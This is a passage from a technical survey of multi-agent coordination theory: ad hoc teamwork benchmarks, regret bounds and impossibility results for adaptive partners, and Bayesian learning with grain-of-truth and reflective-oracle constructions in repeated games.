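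ROTATE had the highest average payoff in five of six cooking and foraging tasks, each with 9 to 13 unseen test partners. In the foraging task, its agents collected 89.5 per cent of the food, compared with 19.0 per cent for agents trained against payoff-minimizing partners. The payoff-minimizing method did best only in the remaining task, a kitchen where each player can do well alone. This is consistent with the good maximin results from Villin and colleagues, whose partners came from a fixed population trained to cook. Maximin seems to work when the set of partners already excludes saboteurs.

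ROTATE's agents were still far from optimal with some partners. Depending on the task, their worst result with any test partner was between 34 and 79 per cent of the estimated best response.

### Whether a designer can avoid choosing the partners

All three objectives require choosing a set of partners. The Bayesian objective averages over the set using a prior. Maximin and minimax regret don't use a prior, but their solutions still depend on which partners are in the set.

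Minimax regret comes closest in the one-round lever game, where C can include every possible partner. Adding partners who randomize or never pull leaves the minimax regret at 0.890, because regret is largest with a partner who sticks to one lever. This guarantee is very weak, since the player can still lose 0.89 of a possible payoff of 1, but maximin guarantees nothing over the same set.

Methods that generate partners also need a rule for which partners to include. Wang and colleagues require a minimum level of competence. Chaudhary and colleagues train a generative model on examples of cooperative play and restrict the adversary to partners the model can produce. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and Carroll, 2025) requires each partner to be a best response to some possible partner. In the lever game, that condition keeps the ten partners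 who each stick to one lever. It excludes the partner who never pulls only if everyone else must pull a lever, since every policy is a best response to a partner who does nothing.

Another way to cover unknown partners is to assume that they resemble known ones. Villin and colleagues prove that if every real partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, the maximin policy's lowest payoff falls by less than εT²r/2, where T is the number of steps and r the largest reward per step. The distance between two partners is the total difference between their action probabilities in the situation where they differ most. In their Prisoner's Dilemma test, with ε = 0.5, the permitted fall is 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25 points. The policy was guaranteed only 3 points with the training partners, so the bound is useless in this test, although the lowest score stayed at 3.00. In the lever game, a partner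 who always pulls lever 3 and one who always pulls lever 4 are as far apart as two partners can be, so training with one gives no guarantee about the other.

Statistical guarantees have the same limit. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for selecting policies that avoid specified harms with a chosen level of confidence, but the designer must supply a list of possible teammate policies. The method also assumes that teammates will behave as they did when the data were collected, whatever the new agent does, which is not true of partners who adapt.

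## Partners who adapt: an impossibility result for repeated play

Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no learning algorithm can make mistakes early in a long game, find out how its partner responds, and then recover with every adaptive partner. This holds even when all the partners forgive every mistake.

In this setting, a player and a partner repeat the same game forever. The player knows the payoffs and sees the partner's action after each round, but does not know the partner's strategy. Let V(π, φ) be the long-run average payoff per round when the player follows strategy π and the partner follows φ.

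### Two kinds of regret

Loftin and Oliehoek compare the player with a set E of alternative strategies, which they call experts. In the lever game, each expert pulls the same lever in every round. The player's adaptive regret is

max_{e∈E} V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

Adaptive regret is how much more the best expert would have averaged if it had played from the start. It takes into account that the partner might have behaved quite differently with that expert.

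External regret, the more common measure, keeps the partner's actions as they were. Over s rounds, it is the expected value of

max_{e∈E} (1/s) Σₙ [ G(e, bₙ) − G(aₙ, bₙ) ]

where aₙ and bₙ are the actions of the player and the partner in round n, and G gives the payoff. It measures what the player lost by responding badly to the partner's actions, but ignores any effect the player had on those actions.

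### Partners who never forgive

Loftin and Oliehoek illustrate the difference with a small game in which the partner has a safe option, b3.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays b1 until the player plays a2, then plays b3 forever. Another plays b2 until the player plays a1, then also plays b3 forever. Both strategies are called grim triggers. A player who always plays a1 averages 2 with the first partner, and one who always plays a2 averages 2 with the second.

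No strategy averages 2 with both, because whatever the player does in the first round sets off one of the triggers. Suppose the player picks a1 with probability p and a2 otherwise, then sticks with that action:

- with the b1 partner, the average is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p
- with the b2 partner, the average is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

The lower of the two is highest at p = ½, where both are 1.5. So whatever the player does, its adaptive regret is at least 0.5 with one of these partners.

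External regret does not measure this loss. Once the partner has switched to b3, both of the player's actions earn 1, so average external regret goes to zero. But the player still earns only 1 per round, when a different first move would have earned 2.

Loftin and Oliehoek argue that grim triggers are plausible even between agents who want to cooperate, because an agent could reasonably switch to a safe strategy when its partner does not behave as expected. They then consider what happens if no partner uses a grim trigger.

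### Flexible and open-ended partners

A partner is flexible if a trial of fixed length always gives a good estimate of what an expert would earn. Formally, each expert e has a long-run value μₑ, and there are constants c and r > ¼ such that, after any history, following e for s rounds gives an average payoff within c/sʳ of μₑ in expectation. If c = 1 and r = ½, for example, a trial of 100 rounds is off by at most 0.1 on average. Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo's strategic experts algorithm, published in 2003, guarantees no adaptive regret with flexible partners.

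Fictitious play, which responds to the frequencies of the player's past actions, is not flexible. Suppose the player in the game above plays a1 for n rounds and then tries a2 for n/2 rounds. The partner still plays b1 throughout the trial, so a2 earns 0, although its long-run value is 2. This happens however large n is, so no fixed c and r can cover every case.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if

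V(e, φ | h) = μₑ

for every expert e and every history h, where V(e, φ | h) is the long-run average from following e after h. Such a partner forgives any mistake, but there is no limit on how long this takes. Fictitious play is open-ended with respect to fixed actions whenever the players share payoffs, because a player who sticks to one action eventually outweighs any finite past. All flexible partners are open-ended, and grim triggers are neither.

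### The theorem

The theorem uses the game with N identical levers, where a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. For any N of at least 3, any learning algorithm and any small positive number d, there is an open-ended partner with whom

adaptive regret ≥ ½ [ (N − 2)/N − d ]²

Since d can be arbitrarily small, the bound is about 0.056 for three levers and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches ½ as the number of levers grows. With ten levers, playing some lever every round would have averaged 1 per round with this partner, while the learner averages at most about 0.68.

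The proof turns on whether the learner eventually settles on one lever.

**Learners who settle.** If a learner always settles eventually, then with a partner who pulls at random it will almost certainly have settled by some round. Since there are ten levers, there must be at least one, say lever 7, that it settles on with probability at most 1/10. A different partner could pull at random until that round, then pull lever 7 whenever the learner's last pull was lever 7 and at random otherwise.

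The new partner is open-ended, because lever 7 always has a long-run value of 1 and every other lever has a value of 1/10. But a learner that has settled on lever 3 sees exactly what it would have seen with the random partner, so it never returns to lever 7. Its average is at most 1/10 from the chance that it settled on lever 7, plus 1/10 from random matches, plus d. With N levers, its regret is at least (N − 2)/N − d.

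A learner who never settles eventually leaves every lever. A partner who knows the algorithm can calculate how long the learner is likely to stay on its current lever, pull at random for that long, and then match the learner's lever until the learner leaves it. Every lever has a long-run value of 1, because a learner who stayed on it long enough would then get a match on every pull.

This learner almost never outlasts the partner's delay. After each switch, the partner sets a new delay that the learner is half as likely to outlast as the previous one, so the chance that the learner ever outlasts a delay is at most d. If it outlasts none, it sees only random pulls and averages 1/N. Its regret is therefore at least (N − 1)/N − d.

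Loftin and Oliehoek give a simpler version in their conference slides, using the game with a safe option. If the partner expects the player to try a1 for n rounds and then switch, it plays b3 for n + 1 rounds and moves to b1 only if the player is still playing a1. The player switches after seeing a1 earn 1 per round, though it would soon have earned 2 if the player had kept playing it. Longer trials don't help, because the partner waits longer too.

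A learner could choose at random, at the start, whether it will ever settle. Let g be the probability that it never settles when its partner pulls at random. The partner who favours lever 7 then causes a regret of at least (N − 2)/N − g − d, and the partner who delays causes at least g[(N − 1)/N − d]. With ten levers and a negligible d, these bounds are 0.8 − g and 0.9g. The learner minimises the larger of the two by setting g ≈ 0.42, which makes both about 0.38. Loftin and Oliehoek use a weaker bound of 0.32 to get a simpler formula.

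| Levers | Regret if the learner always settles | Regret if it never settles | Regret for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.320 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.480 |

These are all lower bounds, for d close to 0.

### How much the theorem rules out

This result is stronger in one way than the earlier one about partners who play from a random table. Those partners gave the player nothing to learn, whereas here some lever always has a long-run value of 1, and the player can switch to it at any time.

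The theorem constructs a different partner for each algorithm, and a partner who defeats one learner may be easy for another. A player who always pulls lever 3 averages 1 with the partner who delays. Fictitious play is also an easy partner in this game because it follows any player who sticks to one lever. Fictitious play shows that flexibility is too narrow an assumption, but it isn't an example of the partners in the proof. A designer who thinks those partners are very unlikely can accept the theorem and still expect a good average result.

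Changing the measure of regret does not avoid the problem. Loftin and Oliehoek also define open-ended regret, which compares the player's payoff with what an expert could still earn after the worst possible history. In the grim-trigger example, an expert could then earn only 1, because the worst history has already set off the trigger. The player who mixes evenly averages 1.5, so its open-ended regret is −0.5. With open-ended partners, however, an expert can earn the same amount after any history, so both kinds of regret are equal and the same bound applies.

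The general theorem also depends on partners that may not be computable. If a computable learner never settles, the partner can find the right delay by simulating the learner further and further ahead. If the learner might settle, the simulation may never reach the required probability of a switch and so may never end. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether some computable algorithm has no adaptive regret with every computable open-ended partner, and no published answer seems to have appeared since. Such an algorithm would have to settle sometimes but not always, because computable partners defeat learners that always settle and learners that never do.

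### Limiting what the partner remembers

More recently, researchers have sought guarantees by restricting memory. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) study a measure that equals adaptive regret when memory is unrestricted. (They note that "adaptive regret" also has an unrelated meaning in online learning, the largest external regret over any stretch of rounds.) They prove that no algorithm can make the average regret vanish unless both the opponent and the alternative strategies have limited memory. If the alternative strategies can change over time, they must also change slowly.

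Limiting a partner's memory to a fixed number of rounds isn't enough to avoid the impossibility result, because the partner can store information in its own actions. For example, the grim trigger that starts with b1 needs to remember only the previous round. It plays b3 if the player's last action was a2 or its own last action was b3, and b1 otherwise.

Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of the past to fade exponentially. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action after one must be at least 1 − γᴸ⁺¹ times its probability after the other, for some constant γ below 1. With γ = ½ and nine matching rounds, this factor is about 0.999, so behaviour after the two histories is nearly identical. Under this condition and with slowly changing alternatives, average regret can vanish, although the general method requires an optimization step that may be computationally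 infeasible. They also give an efficient algorithm for opponents whose strategies change slowly.

This condition excludes some very cooperative partners. For example, a partner who always copies the player's last choice pulls lever 3 with probability 1 after some histories and 0 after others. Even when two histories have no recent rounds in common, the condition requires the smaller probability to be at least 1 − γ times the larger, so the smaller can't be 0 when the larger is 1. Fictitious play violates the condition for the same reason, and also because it gives old rounds as much weight as new ones.

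### Requiring the partner to adapt rationally

The partners in the proof behave strangely for agents who share the learner's payoff. For instance, the partner who delays gives up matches it could have had immediately. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest that future work assume partners adapt only in ways that make sense given their beliefs.

One version of this idea is computational rationality, which treats each strategy as a machine and requires the partner to use the smallest machine that is a best response to its beliefs about the player. If the partner is certain that the player will always play a1, the grim trigger is not computationally rational, because always playing b1 earns as much with a smaller machine. If the partner thinks that always-a1 and always-a2 are equally likely, adapting is worth the extra complexity, because any fixed action averages 1, while finding out which player it has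 met and responding to that averages 2.

Another version is the cognitive hierarchy, a model from behavioural economics. Level 0 might contain every strategy that ignores the history of play. A level-1 player responds optimally to some belief about level-0 players, and higher levels also take their partner's adaptation into account. A designer could then assume that no partner is above a certain level.

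In the lever game, this second restriction excludes no partners by itself. Level 0 includes a player who pulls every lever with equal probability, and all strategies earn 1/N with that player. Any strategy, including those in the proof, is therefore a best response for a partner who believes it has met such a player. Combining the two restrictions helps, because the smallest machine for a partner with that belief pulls one lever forever. But Loftin and Oliehoek did not prove a regret guarantee under either restriction.

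*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) instead uses a cognitive hierarchy for training. Level-0 agents each follow one fixed convention, and level-1 agents can each adapt to a limited set of conventions. The final agent trains with both kinds. An agent trained only with fixed partners learns to follow whatever convention it meets, even a poor one, because none of its training partners could switch. The *ConventionPlay* agent has to test which conventions its partner knows and steer the partner towards the best one. The paper reports better results than existing methods with partners who know several conventions. This is useful evidence about partners like those used in training, but it gives no guarantee about others.

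### Socially intelligent partners

Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, propose a different restriction. They call a group of agents socially intelligent if its members meet two conditions:

- **Consistency.** Over a fixed number of rounds, each agent very probably has a low average regret, whoever its partner is. The main version of this condition uses external regret.
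- **Compatibility.** Any two members very probably do about as well together as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. In the lever game with equal payoffs, this means matching in nearly every round.

Consistency is achievable because it doesn't use adaptive regret. Multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more, has an expected total external regret of at most √(T ln N / 2) over T rounds with N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1.

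*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) explains why neither consistency nor compatibility is enough alone. Consistent agents can settle on an inferior equilibrium, such as choosing a lever with a payoff of 1 when another has a payoff of 2. Compatible agents may use grim triggers, since these do no harm as long as the agents play each other and never make mistakes. Çelikok and colleagues add that in a game of fixed length, even a forgiving partner may take so long to forgive that the effect is the same as a grim trigger.

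To show that agents can meet both conditions, Loftin and colleagues construct a group whose members share a convention. Each member follows the convention until its own regret reaches a threshold, then switches permanently to a consistent algorithm such as multiplicative weights. Two members playing together will almost always keep to the convention, and a member paired with an outsider still has low external regret.

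### The secret code

Loftin and colleagues show that the definition of a socially intelligent group does not guarantee that agents who cooperate well with their own group will also cooperate with outsiders. Any such group can be modified to use an arbitrary sequence of opening moves as a secret code. Every member of the modified group starts by playing its part of the code. If the other player does the same, they cooperate as before. Otherwise, the member switches to some arbitrary consistent strategy.

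The modified group is still socially intelligent, because its members always recognize each other and lose at most a few rounds. With ten levers and a code of six moves, a stranger has a one in a million chance of guessing the code. Knowing that the members are compatible with each other therefore doesn't help the stranger, and cooperating with every socially intelligent agent is as hard as cooperating with every consistent one.

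Loftin and colleagues state that this is impossible in general, citing the 2022 theorem. But some partners in that proof are not consistent. For example, the partner who favours lever 7 keeps pulling at random after a learner has settled on lever 3. It matches one round in ten, although it could match every round by pulling lever 3, so its external regret is 0.9 per round.

In a coordination game with known payoffs, a stranger can learn to coordinate with any consistent partner, given enough rounds. The stranger can pull one of the best levers in every round, and a consistent partner must eventually match it or it would have high external regret. With ten levers, 1,000 rounds and a partner using multiplicative weights, the expected number of mismatches is at most √(1,000 × ln 10 / 2) ≈ 34. This strategy does not help at the first meeting, and it requires the partner to follow, because two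 strangers who commit to different levers will never match.

The secret code does more harm when players have private preferences. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, study games where each player knows only its own payoffs. Members of the group use their opening moves to tell each other what they want. A stranger who gets the code wrong may never learn what its partner wants, because a partner who has switched to a consistent strategy has no reason to reveal its preferences. Committing to one action is risky, since an action that suits one kind of partner may be worthless to another. Loftin and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, the partner can receive nothing in every round even though a good equilibrium would have given it the maximum payoff. They therefore study how to learn the group's conventions from recordings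 of its members playing together.

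## Bayesian learning of a partner and the grain of truth problem

For each learning algorithm, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a partner that defeats it. A Bayesian player updates its prior over partners after each round and plays a best response to the resulting beliefs, rather than trying to prepare for every such partner. How well this works depends on whether the prior gives any probability to its actual partner.

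### Learning from a small prior, and from none

Suppose a player gives probability 0.01 to a partner who always pulls lever 3, and 0.99 to one who picks among the ten levers uniformly at random. If the partner then pulls lever 3 in each of the first k rounds, Bayes' rule gives

P(always lever 3) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ᵏ)

| Pulls of lever 3 seen | Probability of "always lever 3" | Forecast that lever 3 comes next |
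|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.990 | 0.991 |

Suppose the partner always pulls lever 7 instead. The first pull rules out "always lever 3", so the player becomes certain that the partner is random. After a thousand identical pulls, the player will still give lever 7 a probability of 0.1, because its prior gave "always lever 7" a probability of zero and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

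A low prior harms the player much less than a prior of zero. A round is a surprise if the player gave the partner's actual pull a probability below ½. If the partner's strategy is deterministic and has prior probability w, each surprise at least doubles the probability of that strategy, and no round lowers it. There can therefore be at most log₂(1/w) surprises, which is six when w is 0.01. This bound doesn't limit how late the surprises can come.

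### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The partner may be learning too. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which this turns out well:

- The players repeat a game forever, see each other's actions, know their own payoffs, and value later payoffs less than earlier ones.
- Each player always plays a best response to its beliefs.
- Each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategy the other really follows. Kalai and Lehrer called this a grain of truth.

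Then for any ε above zero, play eventually becomes almost indistinguishable from an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning one in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. This holds even if the players don't know each other's payoffs.

The players learn to predict what will happen, but not necessarily each other's full strategies. If both players settle on lever 3, one player may never find out whether the other would have followed it to lever 5.

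*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies that meets the third condition in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever prior a player has over this set, its best response is also in the set. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the set no longer contains the best response.

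The same thing happens with ten levers. Suppose both players give probability 0.001 to each of the ten strategies "always pull lever j" and 0.99 to random pulling. All levers look equally good at first. Suppose one player pulls lever 3 and the other pulls lever 7. Each now thinks there is a 0.01 chance that the other always pulls the same lever, which makes that lever worth 0.109 and every other lever 0.099. They therefore swap levers and fail to match again. Each has now seen the other change levers, so each becomes certain that its partner is random.

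Each player was copying the other's last pull, a strategy that neither prior included. Adding copying to the priors doesn't solve the problem, because a player who suspects its partner is copying should sometimes repeat its own last pull. The priors would then need to include rules for when to repeat, and the best response might change again.

### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, shows that this circularity is hard to avoid. The paper strengthens a theorem he published in 1997, and its final version appeared in 2005. Nachbar considers a set of strategies for each player, which one can think of as the strategies the other player believes possible. He then states three conditions:

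- Learnability: if the players follow any strategies from these sets, each one's forecasts of the next round become accurate, except in a vanishing share of rounds.
- Consistency: for every ε above zero, each player's own set contains a strategy that stays within ε of a best response to its beliefs, after every history it considers possible.
- Diversity: the sets include simple variants of the strategies in them. If one player's set contains a deterministic strategy, the other's set contains a strategy that applies any chosen relabelling to the first player's actions, such as "pull the next lever along". And if a set contains a strategy that randomizes, it also contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.

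Diversity prevents a designer from choosing beliefs that already amount to an agreement. Examples of diverse sets are the ten strategies that each always pull one lever, all strategies with a memory of k rounds, and all strategies that a computer program can follow.

Nachbar proves that no beliefs meet all three conditions in a large class of games. With identical levers, the proof works as follows:

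1. Take any deterministic strategy for the first player. By diversity, the second player's set contains one that always pulls the next lever along. Nachbar calls this an evil twin.
2. By learnability, the first player comes to forecast the twin's pulls accurately, and therefore expects to score about 0 in the coming rounds.
3. Pulling at random would earn 0.1 per round with any partner, so the first player's strategy is not close to a best response.

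Every deterministic strategy has such a twin, so consistency fails. The second part of diversity extends the proof to strategies that randomize. If such a strategy were almost optimal, its deterministic counterpart would be too, which the twin argument already rules out.

The theorem applies when the most a player can guarantee with a single fixed action is less than what it can always earn by responding well to a partner whose action probabilities it knows. In the ten-lever game, these amounts are 0 and 0.1. The theorem applies regardless of how much the players value the future.

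Nachbar concludes that consistent, learnable beliefs must include some assumption about equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that Bayesian players will fail to coordinate. If the two players in the earlier example had both happened to pull lever 3 in the first round, each would have stayed on it and soon become nearly certain, correctly, that the other would too.

### Norman's reply

Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that learnability is too strong a requirement. In a coordination game, the evil twin lowers its own payoff as much as its partner's. Two players who respond well to accurate forecasts would never keep miscoordinating, so they don't need to be able to learn that pattern. Norman therefore requires only that the players learn to forecast the play produced by their own near-best responses. He proves that this, together with consistency,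 is enough for play to approach an ε-Nash equilibrium.

An impossibility result remains under the weaker requirement, but it covers fewer games and applies only to impatient players. The twin must now be a best response in each round. In the lever game, the best response to any pull is to match it, so no such twin exists. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a competent opponent is such a twin, so the difficulty remains.

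Norman also gives a positive result for games where the equilibria in a single round are exactly the matching pairs of actions. Suppose each player knows that the other's strategy depends on at most the last κ rounds, and has a uniform prior over all such strategies. If κ is large enough, this set of strategies contains near-best responses that the players can learn. The proof relies on a strategy that randomizes until the players match and then plays predictably, for example by staying on that lever. With ten levers, players who both did this from the start would need ten rounds on average to match.

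This is the most encouraging of the Bayesian results for a coordinator, since neither player needs to favour a particular lever beforehand. But Norman's proof shows only that suitable strategies exist. A player with the same prior may have other near-best responses, and the proof doesn't show that separate designers would choose compatible ones. The players must also know the limit on memory, not just that memory is finite, because otherwise the partner could do something new arbitrarily late in the game.

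### Uncertainty about payoffs

Foster and Young (2012), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show how serious the remaining difficulty is. They consider matching pennies played for prizes such as an ice cream cone, a milkshake or a bag of chips, where neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. For players who care only about the current round, the argument has three steps:

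1. If both players were certain to show a particular side and both forecast this correctly, one of them would want to switch. So if both forecast well, at least one must be randomizing.
2. A rational player randomizes only when its forecast makes both sides worth exactly the same to it.
3. After any number of rounds, a player can have reached only finitely many different forecasts, but its tastes come from a continuous range. The probability of an exact tie is therefore zero.

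Foster and Young extend this to patient players and to other two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever their initial beliefs. The forecasts are bad in almost every round according to the manuscript's abstract, but "a positive fraction of the time" according to the abstract of the published version, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001).

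Coordination games are less vulnerable because they have equilibria in which no player randomizes. If every payoff in the lever game changed by up to 0.01, two players who both pulled lever 3 would still be best responding to each other. Small payoff differences may even help, because they make a player unlikely to be indifferent among all ten levers.

### Reflective oracles

Norman solves the problem for some coordination games by weakening one of Nachbar's conditions. Leike and colleagues instead construct a very large set of strategies that contains its own best responses.

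If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, each simulation contains another, without end. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that avoids this. A program can query it about whether some program, given a particular history, takes a certain action with probability above p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p, no if it is below, and possibly a random answer if it is exactly p. The program in the query may itself use the oracle.

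The oracle can avoid a paradox by answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to pull left than right, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program pulls left exactly half the time, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

The set of strategies contains everything that a program with random numbers and access to the oracle can do, so it includes every computable strategy. It also includes best responses to beliefs about the set. To choose between levers A and B, a player can construct a program that outputs A with probability

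½ [1 + V(A) − V(B)]

where V is the lever's expected future payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. The answer identifies the better lever and, if they are equally good, makes the choice. An ordinary program can't always do this, because no finite amount of precision may be enough to distinguish a tie from a tiny difference.

Programs can be numbered, so a prior can give positive probability to every strategy in the set. The set also contains the players' best responses, so the priors have a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bayesian players with such priors meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any repeated game with computable payoffs, which it says the 2016 paper had not fully established.

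No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. A program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, but it never indicates how close the latest guess is. Their construction searches through partial oracles. At stage k, a partial oracle answers the first k questions to the nearest 1/2ᵏ, and the search checks it for contradictions by running the relevant programs for k steps.

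### How the construction escapes the impossibility results

The set meets Nachbar's learnability and consistency conditions and is closed under relabelling. It fails the part of the diversity condition that requires a deterministic counterpart for every randomizing strategy.

Wyeth and colleagues show this with two actions and a numbered list of all the programs. In round t, their strategy queries the oracle for program t's action and takes the opposite one. If program t is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in that round. Every deterministic program is on the list, so each one takes an action in some round that the strategy could not take. The step in Nachbar's proof that replaces the strategy with a deterministic one and finds its twin therefore fails.

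Foster and Young's argument fails for another reason. It requires payoffs that can be any real number in some range, but Wyeth and colleagues allow only computable payoffs, which are too few to fill a range. The oracle's treatment of programs that never finish also affects the players' beliefs, and this can make two actions exactly equal in value. Bayesian players who care little about the future therefore come close to choosing each action with equal probability in matching pennies.

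### Learning an unknown game

If the players don't know the game either, best responses to their beliefs may not be enough. A player who thinks an unfamiliar action could do permanent damage may never try it, and may therefore never learn that it is safe.

Thompson sampling makes the player explore by drawing one possible world, which includes the game and the other players, at random according to its current beliefs. The player acts for a while as if that world were real, then draws again using its updated beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all players do this with suitable priors over the worlds that programs with the oracle can generate, then for every ε > 0 the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The players need not know at the start that other players exist.

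The single-player guarantee also applies to coordination, because a computable partner in a computable game is one of the possible worlds the player considers. A player using Thompson sampling therefore eventually responds almost optimally to any such partner, including one that adapts.

This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result for adaptive partners, because the standard is easier to meet. It discounts later payoffs, so a player can ignore a partner who takes too long to respond. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a partner who starts matching a lever after 100 more rounds and then matches it forever is worth about 0.00003 times as much as one who starts immediately. The standard also takes the history so far as given, so a player who has set off a grim trigger is still playing optimally if it makes the best of what remains.

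### What a coordinator gains

These results are long-run guarantees, so they don't help at a first meeting. The convergence theorems also don't give a time by which the players will have learned, even if we ignore the computation needed to find best responses. The limit on the number of surprises gives some idea of the delay. If the prior halves a strategy's probability for each extra bit in its program, a partner with a 1,000-bit program can surprise the player up to about 1,000 times.

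Convergence to an equilibrium also guarantees little about the payoff. With ten identical levers, it is an equilibrium for both players to pull uniformly at random, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium is worth 0.1 per round, and no equilibrium is worth less, since either player can guarantee that much by pulling at random. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore guarantees no more in this game than the players could get from the first round without learning anything.

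Bayesian players may still be unlikely to end up pulling levers at random. Random pulling requires all ten levers to remain exactly equal in value, and if a player believes its partner slightly favours lever 3, lever 3 becomes the only best response. A few chance matches could create such a belief. But this argument concerns what is likely under ordinary priors, and the general theorems don't exclude this bad equilibrium.

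Both players must also use the same reflective oracle. Suppose there are two levers, left and right, and each player's program asks the oracle whether the other player is more likely to pull left. The program pulls left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. The oracle's answers are consistent only if it answers yes to both, answers no to both, or tosses a separate fair coin for each. These cases correspond to the three equilibria of the one-shot game, so choosing an oracle also chooses an equilibrium.

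Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify, although they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Two companies that built their agents separately could choose different oracles, each consistent, and one agent would then pull left while the other pulled right.

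## Identical options without shared names: why rational players cannot beat chance

Suppose both players reason equally well, want to coordinate, and know this about each other. If they face n identical levers for a single round and have no shared names for them, they still match with probability 1/n, however well they reason.

### One round

Call the players Ann and Bob. Each can number the levers privately, but neither knows how the two lists correspond. Nothing in the game favours one correspondence over another, so each player should treat all of them as equally likely. The rest of the proof is short:

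- Let xⱼ be the probability that Ann pulls the lever she calls j.
- From Bob's standpoint, the lever Ann calls j is equally likely to be any of the n levers.
- The probability that Ann pulls any given lever is therefore Σⱼ xⱼ × (1/n) = 1/n, whatever her policy.
- Bob matches her with probability 1/n, whichever lever he pulls.

Even if Ann always pulls the first lever on her list instead of randomizing, Bob does not know which lever that is. Hu and colleagues make the same point about designers, whose learning rule must produce all relabelled versions of a policy equally often if it receives the problem without labels.

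The earlier 1/n result, for populations with no favourite lever, assumed that partners were spread evenly across the levers. Here the even spread follows from what the players can know about each other. Any reason Ann finds for pulling one lever is an equally good reason for pulling each of the others, so a cleverer partner is no easier to match.

### A sure 0.9 against a ninth of 1

When nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, both players can sort the levers into two groups by payoff. Two players who both pick from a group of k identical levers that each pay v earn v/k on average. They therefore average 1/9, or about 0.11, if they pick from the nine levers that pay 1, and earn 0.9 for certain if they pick the tenth. The tenth would still be the better choice at any payoff above 1/9.

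Choosing randomly between the two groups of levers doesn't help. If each player pulls the tenth lever with probability y and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the expected payoff is 0.9y² + (1 − y)²/9, which is highest at y = 1.

But best responses alone do not lead the players to the tenth lever. If Bob picks at random from the nine, Ann's best response is to pick from the nine too, so this is also an equilibrium, although a poor one. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) describes the extra step the players need, in which each looks for the pair of strategies that would be best for both and plays its own part. When there is only one such pair, each player can find it alone and expect the other to do the same. Ann doesn't need much confidence in Bob to play her part, since by the earlier calculation a probability of just over 0.11 that he pulls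 the tenth lever is enough.

### What each premise contributes

The players in the 1/n argument have no shared names for the levers, no difference in role and no shared random signal. Relaxing each of these premises has a very different effect.

If both players see the levers numbered from 1 to 10, they can match every time by following the same rule, such as "pull the lowest-numbered lever". Shared names make such a rule possible, but the players still have to choose the same one, since "pull the highest-numbered lever" would work just as well. Whether very capable reasoners would find the same option salient is a separate question.

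Having different roles does not help Ann and Bob in the first round. The proof does not require them to use the same policy, so it still holds if both know that Ann leads and Bob follows. The roles help in the second round, when Ann can repeat her first pull and Bob can copy it. They then need 2 − 1/n rounds on average to get their first match.

Players may not need to know their roles in advance. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2020), in *Gradual Guaranteed Coordination in Repeated Win-Lose Coordination Games*, study players with different patience thresholds, the number of rounds for which a player will repeat a choice without seeing any change. If Ann gives up after two rounds and Bob after five, Ann can move to Bob's lever while he is still pulling it.

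A shared random signal helps only if it points to a lever. If a lamp lights up above a randomly chosen lever and both players pull that lever, they match every time. If they both hear the number 7 instead, they gain nothing, because Ann's seventh lever is probably not Bob's.

### Distinctions created by play

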